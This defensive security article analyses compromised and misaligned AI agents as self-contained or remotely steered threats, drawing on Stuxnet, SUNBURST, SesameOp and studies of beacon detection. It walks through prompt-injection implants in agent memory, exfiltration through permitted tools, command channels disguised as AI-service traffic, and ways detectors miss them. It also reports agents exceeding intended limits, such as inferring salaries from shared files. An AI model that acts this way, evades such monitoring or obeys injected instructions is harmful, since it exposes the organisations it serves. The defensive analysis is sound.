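# Self-contained and remotely steered threats from compromised AI agents

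## What separates a self-contained threat from a remotely steered one

Self-contained malware has its goal built in and needs nothing more from its maker once it reaches a computer. Remotely steered malware depends on someone outside who keeps sending it orders. Those orders usually travel over a network, where defenders can look for them or cut the connection.

The same division applies to AI agents, which companies now give access to mail, files and payment systems. An agent that has gone wrong is a *self-contained threat* if it already has a goal and can pursue it without further outside instructions, and a *remotely steered threat* if it needs continuing instructions to pursue its controller's aims. The division is less clear for agents than for older software, mostly because an agent that receives no outside instructions can still depend on a network for other things.

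### What an AI agent is and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, looks at the result, and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes the task or needs a person's answer. Nobody writes the steps out beforehand. Given the receipts from a business trip, an agent reads each photograph, works out the vendor and the amount, and files the claim. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill, the agent may ask to look up the company's policy and then try again.

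The model alone could read a receipt but not file it. It contributes only *inference*, which means running a trained model to produce its next output. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs the loop and gives the model its tools, memory and credentials. Tools are the programs the agent can operate, such as a mail client or a command line. Memory is whatever the harness stores between sessions and feeds back to the model later, and credentials are the passwords and access keys that let the agent act on an employee's behalf. Published lists of the parts vary. Anthropic counts the environment in which the agent runs as a separate part, while the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance issued jointly with allied cyber agencies, includes external data sources and planning workflows. On any of these lists, an attacker has several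 places to get in, and the model may be running in a different place from the rest of the agent.

A *compromised agent* works for an attacker who has tampered with its inputs, memory, software or training. The best-known route is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The model follows them because it can't reliably tell its user's instructions from text it is only supposed to process. A *misaligned agent* pursues something its developer and user did not intend, without an attacker having caused it to.

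The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a similar distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which sought advice from industry and researchers on securing agents. The request lists attacks on a model during training or use, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and the risk that "uncompromised models" still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity.

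In its reply to NIST, Anthropic (2026) gave examples of that last risk. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, and the agent deletes both sets when the user meant only the overlap. An agent with no access to email passes on a message by writing it into the description of a calendar invitation. Another, barred from the personnel system, works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. All of these agents stay within their permissions, though the first case is arguably a misunderstanding more than misalignment. Anthropic objects that NIST's existing guidance has no category for such failures, since all seven sample incidents in NIST's publication on incident response begin with "an attacker". Anthropic sells agents and so has a stake in how officials describe their failures,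 but the gap is real and affects what defenders look for.

Compromise and misalignment can be hard to tell apart after the fact. Agents routinely save notes for later use, and Anthropic observes that an agent may, without outside influence, save a mistaken inference and treat it as settled from then on. An attacker can get the agent to save the same bad note by planting misleading text in a document.

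A misaligned agent has no attacker to send it orders from outside, so it is a self-contained threat unless somebody later takes it over. A compromised agent can be either self-contained or remotely steered.

### Four questions

It is tempting to ask simply whether an agent is autonomous. The trouble is that the word covers several things that can come apart, and a defender needs to know about each of them. Four narrower questions separate them:

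1. Where does the purpose come from? An attacker may have supplied it once, or may keep revising it. It may also have come out of training, or out of the agent's own reading of a task.
2. Who chooses the next step? The agent's model may work out each action from what it finds, or someone outside may dictate the actions one at a time.
3. Where does inference run? The model may sit on the victim's hardware, on the attacker's, or on the servers of a company that sells access to it.
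4. What must be sent out for the aim to succeed? Theft of documents fails unless the documents leave. Sabotage may need nothing to leave at all.

The first two questions determine which kind of threat an agent is. An agent is self-contained if it could keep working towards the aim after everyone outside permanently stopped sending instructions, even if a channel for them exists. The other two questions determine how far the agent depends on a network, which is a separate matter.

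The answers can differ. Suppose a firm has an agent that reads suppliers' emails, files the attachments and drafts replies. An attacker sends an invoice with instructions hidden in it. The agent's model treats them as legitimate, and the agent saves a standing rule in its memory to send a copy of every new contract to an outside address. The attacker never contacts the agent again.

Once the attacker's rule is in its memory, this agent needs no further orders. The model chooses each step, including which documents count as contracts and when to send them. But the agent still needs an internet connection, both to reach the model, which the firm rents from a provider, and to send the contracts to the attacker. If the firm cuts its connection, the leak stops. The rule stays in memory, however, so the leak resumes when the connection returns unless somebody has found and deleted the rule.

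Small changes to the story alter the answers:

| Version of the office agent | Source of the purpose | Who chooses the next step | Where inference runs | What must leave the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a saved rule to copy out contracts | Attacker, once | The agent | Provider's servers | The contracts, and requests to the provider |
| Fetches fresh instructions from a web page every morning | Attacker, renewed daily | Attacker sets the task, agent fills in the details | Provider's servers | Requests for orders, requests to the provider, and whatever the orders call for |
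| Follows a saved rule to alter figures in the firm's ledger | Attacker, once | The agent | The firm's own server | Nothing |
| Shares a confidential folder by public link because that finishes a task fastest | The agent's own reading of its task | The agent | Provider's servers | The files, and requests to the provider |

Only the agent that fetches instructions every morning is remotely steered. The one that alters the ledger would keep doing so without a network connection. No attacker is behind the agent that shares a folder, but its traffic could look much like that of the agent copying out contracts, because both send confidential files out of the firm through a tool they are allowed to use.

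A provider that runs the model on its servers is not steering the agent in the relevant sense. Its servers compute the next step from whatever text the harness submits, including hidden instructions that the provider may know nothing about. The provider does matter for interrupting the agent, because it can refuse service.

### Orders, and the traffic that carries them

*Command and control*, or C2, is how an attacker sends orders to compromised machines or agents and receives results. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of attack techniques, notes that attackers commonly try to make this communication resemble normal traffic. An agent can itself serve as the means of C2. *AI Agent*, an entry in MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers attackers who take over an agent already on the victim's system and have it retrieve and carry out their commands.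 Many agents can run commands and reach the internet as part of their ordinary job, so the attacker may have little to install.

A *beacon* is a repeated outgoing connection by which a compromised system checks for new orders. *DNS beacons*, a definition from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, describes one variety, in which the system sends repeated queries through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. The definition also covers queries that carry stolen data out, so the same traffic can serve both purposes. The office agent that fetches a web page every morning is beaconing, although the connection is an ordinary page request.

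An *implant* is malicious code or a malicious instruction that an attacker leaves on a system to take effect later. In an agent, an implant can be a sentence of plain English, like the standing rule about contracts. Some implants do nothing until a particular input or circumstance, called a *trigger*, activates them.

*Egress monitoring* means watching and restricting what leaves a machine or a network, by destination, volume, timing or content. MITRE's *Outbound Traffic Filtering* covers the restricting part, which administrators commonly implement as firewall rules. MITRE's *Filter Network Traffic* recommends blocking unauthorised outgoing traffic to prevent both data theft and command and control. These are separate purposes, even though one firewall may serve both. The agent with the rule about contracts produces no command-and-control traffic for a defender to find, but the contracts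 still have to cross the boundary.

### Two published versions of the distinction

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction for *promptware*, their name for instructions written for a language model that make the application around it behave like malware. They describe promptware without command and control (C2) as a "static, preprogrammed threat" whose behaviour is fixed when it is injected. With C2, the attacker can change the instructions later, and what the application does depends on what it has most recently fetched. They say C2 requires that the first instructions persist, in the application's memory or in documents it rereads, and that the application fetch untrusted content from the internet. They treat C2 as optional because an attacker can complete every other stage of an attack without it.

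Brodt and colleagues' survey of thirty-six incidents and studies, from February 2023 to January 2026, suggests that attackers and researchers have often done without a command-and-control (C2) channel. They mark only two of the thirty-six as having one. Nineteen list data extraction as an outcome, and seventeen of those had no channel for further orders. The office agent is in the same situation, since it receives no further instructions but has to send something out. Brodt and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's three preconditions for such a leak, which do not include a channel for orders: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the ability to communicate externally.

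Many of the thirty-six cases are researchers' demonstrations, so they show what people have tried rather than what criminals prefer. In two further cases, the injected instructions led an agent to run conventional malware that then made its own C2 connection. Brodt and colleagues do not count those as C2 by the promptware itself. That is consistent with their definition, but a defender would still have seen the traffic.

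The word "fixed" is also a problem, because Brodt and colleagues describe promptware that probes the application it has entered for available files and tools, then uses the model's reasoning to work out what to do next. In such a case, the attacker has fixed the purpose but not the steps. So their contrast is best read as an answer to the first of the four questions, about where the purpose comes from and whether anyone can revise it, and it leaves open who chooses the next step.

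*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, considers agents that could run an entire hacking campaign at the level of a leading criminal group. It distinguishes independent deployments from human-directed ones. An independent deployment works without sustained human oversight, either because its operators designed it that way or because they lost control of it. It has to maintain its own infrastructure, obtain its own computing power and money, and avoid being shut down. In a human-directed deployment, the operators can do some of this work, for example by setting up servers in advance or restoring the operation after a defender disrupts it.

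Brodt and colleagues draw the line by whether an agent takes instructions from an operator, whereas Ee and colleagues draw it largely by whether the agent relies on an operator for upkeep. An agent might receive no orders for months and still fail when its operator stops paying for the servers. Ee and colleagues also expect their line to shift, because every human intervention makes the operation easier to trace to its operators, which gives them a reason to make even a directed agent more independent.

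They go on to describe six structures through which a group of agents or infected machines might receive direction:

- Centralised: every machine connects to one controller or a small cluster of controllers, which is simple to run but fails if defenders find and block the centre.
- Tiered: intermediate controllers each manage a group of machines and relay orders from above.
- Peer-to-peer: the machines pass orders to one another, which hides the controller better but spreads updates more slowly.
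- Autonomous: there is no command infrastructure, and each copy acts on logic and target criteria that its makers built in, as the Stuxnet worm did.
- Swarm: the agents reach decisions among themselves, for instance by voting, so that no single member or operator has to originate the orders.
- Changing (Ee and colleagues say "polymorphic"): the group switches between structures as network conditions and defences change.

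In this scheme, the controller of a remotely steered threat can be either a person or an AI agent. For example, an agent on the attacker's own servers could direct a small implant inside the victim's network, and the implant would depend on the agent's orders as much as it would on a person's.

The centralised, tiered and peer-to-peer structures all have a controller, even if it is well hidden, and a machine in any of them is remotely steered if it cannot proceed without that controller's orders. The autonomous structure is self-contained and can operate without communicating. A swarm is harder to classify because it may need no outside instruction as a group, but its members must constantly exchange messages to agree on anything, and much of that traffic may cross networks that defenders watch. A defender who sees compromised agents communicating can tell that they are coordinating, but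 not yet whether anyone outside is directing them.

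## Stuxnet and SolarWinds: the two patterns before AI agents

Both kinds of threat are older than AI agents. Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) built to sabotage uranium enrichment in Iran, carried its full instructions with it. SUNBURST, a backdoor that spread in 2020 through SolarWinds software, did very little until its operators chose a victim and sent commands. Security researchers have reverse-engineered both programs, so there is good evidence about what each one needed from outside and what happened when defenders cut it off.

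### Stuxnet: a plan that travelled with the worm

Stuxnet targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges concentrate uranium. Small industrial computers called controllers set the centrifuges' speed and work the valves. Engineers program such controllers with a Siemens product called Step 7, which runs on Windows computers that often have no connection to the internet or even to the plant's own network. An attacker would therefore have had no dependable way to send orders to malware on those computers.

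Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, describe how the worm could cross that gap. The worm copied itself onto USB sticks, through local networks using flaws in Windows, and into Step 7 project files, so that it ran when an engineer opened the project. They speculate from the worm's features that it spread through an office network first and then went by USB stick to a computer that programs controllers. Each copy also recorded the computers it had passed through. From the samples they collected, the researchers traced about 12,000 infections to ten starting points at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

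Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, argues that contractors carried Stuxnet into the Natanz plant. A contractor's laptop was much easier to infect than the plant, and its owner would eventually connect it to the plant's most critical equipment. Contractors also carried the worm out to their other clients, which is how Langner explains the roughly 100,000 infected computers worldwide. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz.

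Nearly all of those 100,000 computers had nothing to do with centrifuges, so the worm had to identify its targets without outside help. The version that circulated in 2009 and 2010 looked for a particular Siemens controller attached to at least 33 frequency converters. These devices set a motor's speed, and the worm looked for ones from two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. After infecting such a controller, it monitored the speeds the converters reported to check that they were between 807 and 1,210 hertz.

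Falliere and colleagues worked out the timing of Stuxnet's attacks from its code. A counter started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104, rising by at most sixty a minute, which took about thirteen days. Two hours later, the code drove the motors up to 1,410 hertz for fifteen minutes. The counter then reset to zero, so the next wait was about twenty-seven days. The next round slowed the motors to 2 hertz before speeding them up again. Each time a rotor passes through certain critical speeds, it vibrates and can break. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually and baffle the Iranian engineers, because sudden mass destruction would have exposed the operation.

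An earlier version of Stuxnet attacked the valves. *Stuxnet 0.5: The Missing Link*, a 2013 Symantec analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found that this version read the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors and compared them with the numbering and layout at Natanz, where each group of 164 centrifuges had fifteen stages. It scored up to eighteen of these groups and selected the six best matches. It then waited about a month until the plant was running steadily. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then closed valves to build up gas pressure while the operators' screens showed the recording.

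Nobody outside chose these steps as they happened, although Stuxnet did have control servers. An infected computer with an internet connection sent them its name, its network addresses, its Windows version and whether it ran the Siemens software. The server could send back new code to run, but Falliere and colleagues saw no sign that the attackers had sent extra programs this way. The earlier version had even less contact with its makers because its servers could only supply updates. McDonald and colleagues attribute this to the target's isolation, which meant the worm had to work where no order could reach it. If one updated copy got onto a local network, the other infected machines there could fetch the update from it.

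The earlier version was also set to stop contacting its servers after 11 January 2009 but to keep spreading until 4 July. So its makers planned for almost six months in which they would have no link to it.

The attackers could not have called Stuxnet off either. Langner points out that the worm contained nothing that could remove the malicious code from a controller it had already infected. The attackers could have stopped sending new attack routines, but only the plant's own engineers could have cleaned the controllers, by reprogramming them from uninfected computers. Stuxnet was therefore self-contained by the test in the previous section, even though it used a command-and-control channel.

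VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, reported the worm on 17 June 2010 after noticing that it spread through a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files. The oldest sample researchers knew of at the time was a year old. They later learned that someone had submitted the valve-attacking version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, and that no antivirus company had recognised it for about five years.

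Neither discovery relied on control traffic. Stuxnet would have produced suspicious traffic inside the plant's network if Natanz used the Siemens monitoring product that the worm infected, but it is uncertain whether Natanz did. In the laboratory, Langner found that an infected monitoring computer queried its controllers every five seconds for data that no legitimate program had put there. A control-system specialist who looked would have noticed these queries at once, but egress monitoring would not have detected them because they never left the site.

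How much damage Stuxnet did is still unclear. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain, and that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so something else could have caused the plant's problems.

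### SUNBURST: a backdoor that waited for a decision

SUNBURST had no comparable plan. It was a backdoor that attackers inserted into official updates for SolarWinds' Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the security company's first account of the campaign, dates the tampered updates to March through May 2020. The updates carried SolarWinds' own digital signature, so customers who installed them were following standard security advice. Nearly 18,000 customers may have received one, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2020). The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private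 Sector Organizations*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

After installation, the backdoor stayed inactive for a randomly chosen period of twelve to fourteen days. According to *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020), FireEye's follow-up analysis, it then checked that it was running inside Orion and on an organisation's managed network, and did not proceed if the network's name suggested one of SolarWinds' own test systems. It also searched for security and analysis tools. If it found certain ones running, it paused and tried again later, and it changed the settings of some others so that they would not start after the next reboot. It did all this before contacting the attackers, which shows that a remotely steered program can do a fair amount without instructions, provided its makers know in advance that they will want it done every time.

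SUNBURST first contacted the attackers through a lookup in the domain name system (DNS). When a computer looks up a name, ordinary DNS servers pass the request to the server responsible for that domain. The attackers ran the responsible server for avsvmcloud.com, a name that resembles a cloud-hosting service. For each lookup, SUNBURST made up a new name under that domain, which encoded an identifier for the machine and the name of the victim's internal network. The attackers could therefore see which organisation they had got into, while most observers would see only an ordinary lookup.

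The answer to a lookup is normally a network address to connect to. SUNBURST treated it as an order, depending on which range the address fell in:

- Continue: keep waiting, and keep making lookups.
- Activate: get ready to contact a second control server, whose name arrived in a further reply.
- Return to waiting: stop talking to the second server until the operators went through the activation steps again.
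- Shut down: stop, and write a setting to disk that prevents the backdoor from running again.

Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* identifies "continue" as the default reply, which meant that the operators had not yet decided whether a victim interested them. An infected network could stay in this state indefinitely, while the backdoor kept making lookups at random intervals of a minute to nine hours and stole only the details it included in them.

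If the operators wanted to pursue a victim, the second server took over. It communicated over ordinary web connections, in a format that imitated Orion's own usage reports, and could issue eighteen commands, including ones to list files, write a file, start a program or reboot the machine. No single command amounts to espionage, so the operators had to keep choosing which files to read and which machines to try next. If they had all stopped work in the summer of 2020, the program could not have finished the job on its own the way Stuxnet could.

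The operators soon stopped depending on SUNBURST in the networks they cared about. FireEye found them installing other remote-control software, logging in with legitimate credentials and moving from machine to machine. Once they could get in through legitimate remote access, they routinely deleted their tools, including the backdoors.

FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own company, in which the attackers had stolen the tools it used to test clients' defences (Cybersecurity Help, *FireEye reveals global SolarWinds supply chain attack*). It announced its findings on 13 December 2020. According to Eckels and colleagues, the backdoor went undetected for seven months after entering SolarWinds' updates. The attackers' earliest reported file was signed on 24 March, nearly nine months before the announcement.

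SUNBURST had been sending lookups for most of that time. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, saw them begin in April and peak in July. A steered threat produces traffic that defenders can find, but they have to know which traffic matters. The lookups became very useful once FireEye published the domain's name, because many organisations keep DNS records and could search them. Within days the Chinese company RedDrip released a tool for decoding the looked-up names and used it to identify nearly a hundred suspected victims.

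### Seizing a domain, and what that leaves in place

Defenders can use malware's control channel against its operators in three related ways. In a *domain seizure*, they take control of the domain name that the malware contacts, either through a court or through the registrar, the company that manages the name's registration. *Sinkholing* redirects the malware's control traffic to a server that defenders run, which blocks the operators' commands and shows which machines are trying to connect. A *kill switch* is a signal or condition that makes the malware shut itself down. Seizing a domain makes a sinkhole possible, and a kill switch can sometimes work through the same channel.

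In December 2020, GoDaddy, the registrar for avsvmcloud.com, worked with FireEye and Microsoft to change the answer that machines infected with SUNBURST received when they looked up the domain. iTnews' *FireEye, GoDaddy and Microsoft flick SolarWinds SUNBURST 'killswitch'* explains that the new answer was a Microsoft address, in a block already on SUNBURST's list of shutdown addresses. Each infected machine that looked up the domain therefore triggered the backdoor's own shutdown code. Eckels and colleagues think the attackers had probably chosen such addresses to keep the backdoor away from security researchers, in which case defenders used the attackers' own precaution to switch it off.

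The defenders were lucky that the backdoor had a shutdown order. Without one, the seizure would only have left it waiting and still making lookups. That would still have helped a good deal, but someone would have had to find and remove every copy.

FireEye warned in a statement to KrebsOnSecurity that the kill switch would not remove the attackers from networks where they had other backdoors. In the intrusions it had seen, FireEye said, the attackers had "moved quickly to establish additional persistent mechanisms". They had worked hardest on the victims they valued most, so those networks were the most likely to have other backdoors, and some may no longer have had a copy of SUNBURST to switch off.

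A disabled copy doesn't prove that a network is clean either. The operators could disable it themselves, either because the victim didn't interest them or because they had finished there, and both cases leave the same setting on disk. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) recommends searching records across the whole organisation to find out how far the attackers got and how long they stayed. Microsoft sells software for this, but the facts of the case support the advice.

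Defenders had tried a sinkhole on Stuxnet ten years earlier, with a very different result. They redirected the worm's two server names, and from 20 July 2010 Symantec could see infected computers connecting. The figure of 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran, comes from this traffic. But Falliere and colleagues note that the count includes only computers that could reach the servers. The isolated machines used to program controllers mattered most and were the least likely to be counted.

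On 22 August the researchers saw that reports of new infections from Iran had stopped. They concluded that Iran had probably blocked the connections, since nothing suggested that the worm had stopped spreading there. Langner dates the attackers' loss of online control to that block, though they had probably lost most of it some weeks earlier, when the domain names were redirected. Either way, the sabotage code could keep running without the servers or the attackers. The block's clearest effect was that the researchers could no longer see what the worm was doing in the one country it was aimed at.

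The sinkhole depended on the worm sending something out, and a network kill switch depends on the malware receiving an answer. Defenders can stop a program without such a link, but someone then has to reach each machine. Stuxnet quit if it found a certain value in Windows' settings, apparently a marker for computers it should leave alone, and an administrator could in principle have set that value by hand. Stuxnet also had expiry dates for its spread, but its makers fixed them before release, and defenders could not bring them forward remotely.

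### Fixed plans and changing ones

Stuxnet is an imperfect model for a self-contained AI agent because it was independent only in a narrow sense. It reacted to what it found and had alternatives for some setbacks, but its developers had written those alternatives in advance. For example, if the version that attacked valves failed to get a proper pressure reading, it used values the developers had supplied.

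This made the worm brittle. Langner describes the valve attack as so elaborate that almost any change to the plant's configuration would have defeated it, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each group. The worm could not analyze the new arrangement and look for another weakness. When the attackers wanted to target the centrifuges' speed, they had to write new code and get it into the plant again.

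An agent with the goal of reducing the plant's output could read the new configuration, notice that the old method no longer applied and try something else, with no message from outside. The new attempt could easily fail. Langner infers that Stuxnet's makers must have tested it on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, whereas an agent improvising on equipment it had never encountered might well break something too early and alert the engineers. Still, a defender could no longer count on an ordinary change of equipment to end the attack.

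Stuxnet's fixed behaviour also helped investigators. From a sample, Falliere and colleagues could work out when it would act, almost to the day, and what speeds it would set. Langner notes that searching for one file name would have shown whether a computer was safe to use for reprogramming. An investigator who found a compromised agent's saved instructions would learn what the agent was trying to do, but perhaps very little about how it would go about it the next day.

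The SolarWinds operators could change their approach when they found something unexpected in a network, but their instructions reached SUNBURST only through the control channel, so cutting the channel removed that flexibility. An AI agent can use its model to adapt from inside the victim's network, so blocking the attacker's orders may not stop it from adapting. Unlike Stuxnet, though, the agent needs somewhere to run a model.

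## SesameOp: commands hidden in ordinary traffic to an AI service

SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft described in November 2025, got its commands from api.openai.com, the address that companies' own software uses to reach OpenAI's models. Unlike SUNBURST, it did not contact a domain that its attackers controlled.

SesameOp was a conventional, remotely steered backdoor that used an AI company's servers as a place to leave messages. The attackers had not compromised an AI agent, and no model did any reasoning for them. The case matters for agents because a company that adopts them produces a lot of legitimate traffic to the same kind of server.

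### A mailbox in an OpenAI account

Microsoft's incident-response team found SesameOp in July 2025 while investigating a break-in at an unnamed organisation, where attackers had been present for several months. The attackers had installed web shells, small programs on a web server that run commands for whoever can reach them. The web shells received commands from other malicious processes, which the attackers ran by tampering with utilities from Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers, so that the utilities loaded malicious code.

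The investigators searched for more Visual Studio utilities that loaded unusual files and found the programs that connected the web shells to the outside world, including SesameOp. This evidence was on the infected computers, and Microsoft does not report that the traffic to OpenAI had raised any alarm.

The backdoor used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface through which developers could build custom AI agents, called Assistants. Each Assistant has a name, a description and some instructions, and the interface can also store files and messages. Nothing forces an account holder to put anything related to AI in these fields. The attackers built an account's access key into the backdoor, which then worked as follows:

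1. It looked in the account for a file store labelled with the infected computer's name, and created one if there was none.
2. It listed the account's Assistants and read their descriptions. "SLEEP" meant that it should wait, for a time given in a stored message. "Payload" meant that an order was ready.
3. To carry out an order, it fetched the message, deleted the message and the Assistant from the account, decrypted the order and ran it on the infected computer.
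4. It posted the encrypted output as a new message and created an Assistant with the description "Result", which told the attackers that the output was ready.

The attackers had to supply every order, and the backdoor ran each one as program code, whereas Agent Commander steers hijacked assistants with prompts. No model chose the next step, unlike in the GTG-1002 and CLOSEDQUORUM cases.

Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an access key and the account that the attackers had apparently used. A review confirmed that the account had made only limited requests and had never used one of OpenAI's models. This is stronger evidence that the attackers didn't use a model than the backdoor's code alone, since the code shows only what one program could do.

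Disabling the key stopped any copy of SesameOp that relied on it from fetching commands. It did not remove the web shells or the altered utilities, and attackers with another way in could have installed a copy with a new key.

SesameOp used the Assistants API's functions as OpenAI had designed them, so OpenAI had no flaw to fix. OpenAI planned to retire the API anyway on 26 August 2026, according to *Assistants API beta deprecation*, a thread on its developer forum. But attackers could pass commands in the same way through any online service that stores text for its account holders.

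### Malware that imitated a chat request

Malware traffic can also resemble AI traffic without going to an AI company. Akamai, which delivers and protects web traffic, later found malware that contacted an address ending in "chat/completions". OpenAI introduced this ending for requests to its chat models, and many other providers copied it so that software written for OpenAI would work with their models too.

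The malware first tried to reach a fixed network address. If that failed, it used the chat-style address, which belonged to a small program on the cloud service of the Chinese company Tencent. Through it, the attackers could run commands, copy files, take screenshots and steal the settings of remote-access software. Akamai accepts that a model could in theory have been behind the address, but thinks the attackers chose it as camouflage.

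The malware's traffic was poorly disguised. A normal chat request includes an access key, a model name and a list of messages, but the malware sent a block of encoded text with none of these. Akamai looked at 151 such addresses its customers used and found that all the traffic stayed close to the normal format, even though no official standard requires it. A check for missing fields would have caught this sample, but attackers could easily add the fields to the next one.

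In its conclusion, Akamai describes malicious data hidden in traffic "destined for legitimate LLM services", but according to its own analysis this traffic went to the attackers' program on Tencent's cloud. A company that allows connections to OpenAI and blocks every destination it has not approved would have stopped the malware Akamai found but let SesameOp through.

### How defenders look for a control channel

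The simplest method is to compare each destination with lists of known malicious addresses, but it works poorly when attackers share an address with legitimate services. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025) describes a control server at an address in Microsoft's own cloud. Many organisations could not block the surrounding range of addresses without losing services they need.

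Timing can reveal a control channel even if the destination looks harmless. A backdoor that checks for orders every 10 minutes makes 144 connections a day, 48 of them between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. An employee might connect to a website as many times in a day, but in bursts, and rarely all night.

Defenders can measure this by looking at the gaps between connections. The table compares an hour of the backdoor's connections with an invented hour of web browsing:

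| | Gaps between connections (seconds) | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 597, 602, 600, 599, 603, 599 | 600 | 2 | 0.003 |
| Person browsing | 2, 3, 10, 45, 600, 2,940 | 600 | 1,068 | 1.78 |

Both average one connection every ten minutes, so they are better distinguished by the *coefficient of variation* in the last column than by the number of connections. Attackers often add some randomness to the wait, but a modest amount doesn't help them much. If every wait between 480 and 720 seconds were equally likely, the coefficient would still be only about 0.12. SUNBURST's waits, which ranged from a minute to nine hours, would have been much harder to recognise.

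Some real malware is almost as regular as the invented backdoor. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) examines recorded traffic from a computer infected with the IcedID malware. The malware checked in about every 302 seconds, varying by less than a second, over at least 69 connections. In the same recording, uninfected computers produced far more traffic just by joining the company's network and logging in, so an analyst who started with the busiest machines would have examined uninfected ones first.

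Plenty of harmless software also connects at regular intervals, such as programs that check for updates, so defenders look for other clues, such as the pattern of domain names. Some malware generates long lists of random-looking names and tries them until one works, which leaves a trail of failed lookups. SUNBURST instead used a new name under the same domain for each lookup.

More careful attackers may leave no such trail. In *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries*, Alageel and Maffeis (2025) measured the traffic of malware used by groups that target particular organisations and try to stay hidden for a long time. Lookups made up a smaller share of this malware's traffic than of legitimate traffic. They conclude that defenders who rely on generated names, regular timing or frequent traffic will miss these groups. SesameOp's control channel used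 only the domain name of a well-known AI company.

When a program opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the encryption methods it supports. Tools called JA3 and JA4 turn this list into a short fingerprint that tends to be the same whenever the same software connects. A defender can then notice, for example, that a connection labelled as a web browser's actually comes from a script. The fingerprint does not reveal the software's purpose, though. AI agents also connect without a browser, so a non-browser fingerprint alone does not show that a connection is malicious.

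The amount and direction of data can also help reveal malicious traffic. Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Striking Back At Cobalt*, studied Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for testing companies' defences that criminals and spies also use. It can make its control traffic look like visits to Amazon or other popular sites. But when the malware checks for orders and finds none, the exchange is usually the same small size each time, which makes it easy to spot. When the malware sends stolen files, the infected computer sends more data than it receives, whereas somebody browsing the web mostly receives data. Direction is probably a weaker clue for AI agents, because an agent may send a model a long document and get a short answer back.

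These clues are all in the traffic, but software on the computer can also record which program opened each connection. For SesameOp, this would have been the most useful clue. Microsoft published a query that lists every program connecting to api.openai.com, with the number of connections, computers and days. A programming utility that contacts OpenAI every day for months would stand out in this list if nobody had a reason to connect it.

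### How often the detectors are wrong

Published error rates for beacon detectors vary widely, and the tests behind them differ so much that nobody can rank the detectors from them.

Parssegny and colleagues trained their detector on the size, direction and similar properties of traffic, without reading its contents. They report average F1 scores between 0.78 and 1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. The detector scored 0.99 on a recording of a real attack in which the malware imitated a site from the training data, but it did worse on real attacks that imitated a site missing from that data. This test is more relevant to SesameOp than most because Cobalt Strike disguises its traffic, though in each case the traffic still went to the attackers' own server.

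Alageel and Maffeis tested their detector, EarlyCrow, on malware they had kept out of its training data. It reached an average F1 score of 0.93 and raised false alarms on 0.74 per cent of harmless traffic. These are good results, but the false alarms could still take a lot of work to check. If an organisation's computers formed 100,000 harmless pairings with outside servers in a day, EarlyCrow would raise 740 false alarms at this rate, and on most days there might be no real attack.

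False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the traffic. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) presents a detector for organisations with little money or computing power. On one recording of a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled together, the detector caught all 646 malicious events and wrongly flagged two of 12,077 harmless ones, or 0.017 per cent. On a different recording, its fast first stage alone wrongly flagged 6.61 per cent of harmless events.

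*Whetstones* (2026) applied the coefficient of variation to events on a computer instead of network connections, and treated any process with a coefficient below 1.5 as suspicious. This caught all fifteen malicious processes and wrongly flagged one of fifteen harmless ones, a script that an administrator had probably scheduled. Thirty processes are far too few to give a reliable rate. *Whetstones* also argues that malicious agents can't avoid regularity, because they must keep scanning, checking in for orders and making sure they are still installed. This argument is weaker for a self-contained agent, which has no orders to check for.

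Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, found that a widely used detector gave ordinary traffic between agents and their tools a beacon score of zero, although machine-generated traffic might be expected to cause many false alarms. However, the runs lasted only a minute and simulated control traffic also scored zero, so the result does not measure how often the detector misses control traffic.

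### Egress monitoring, step by step

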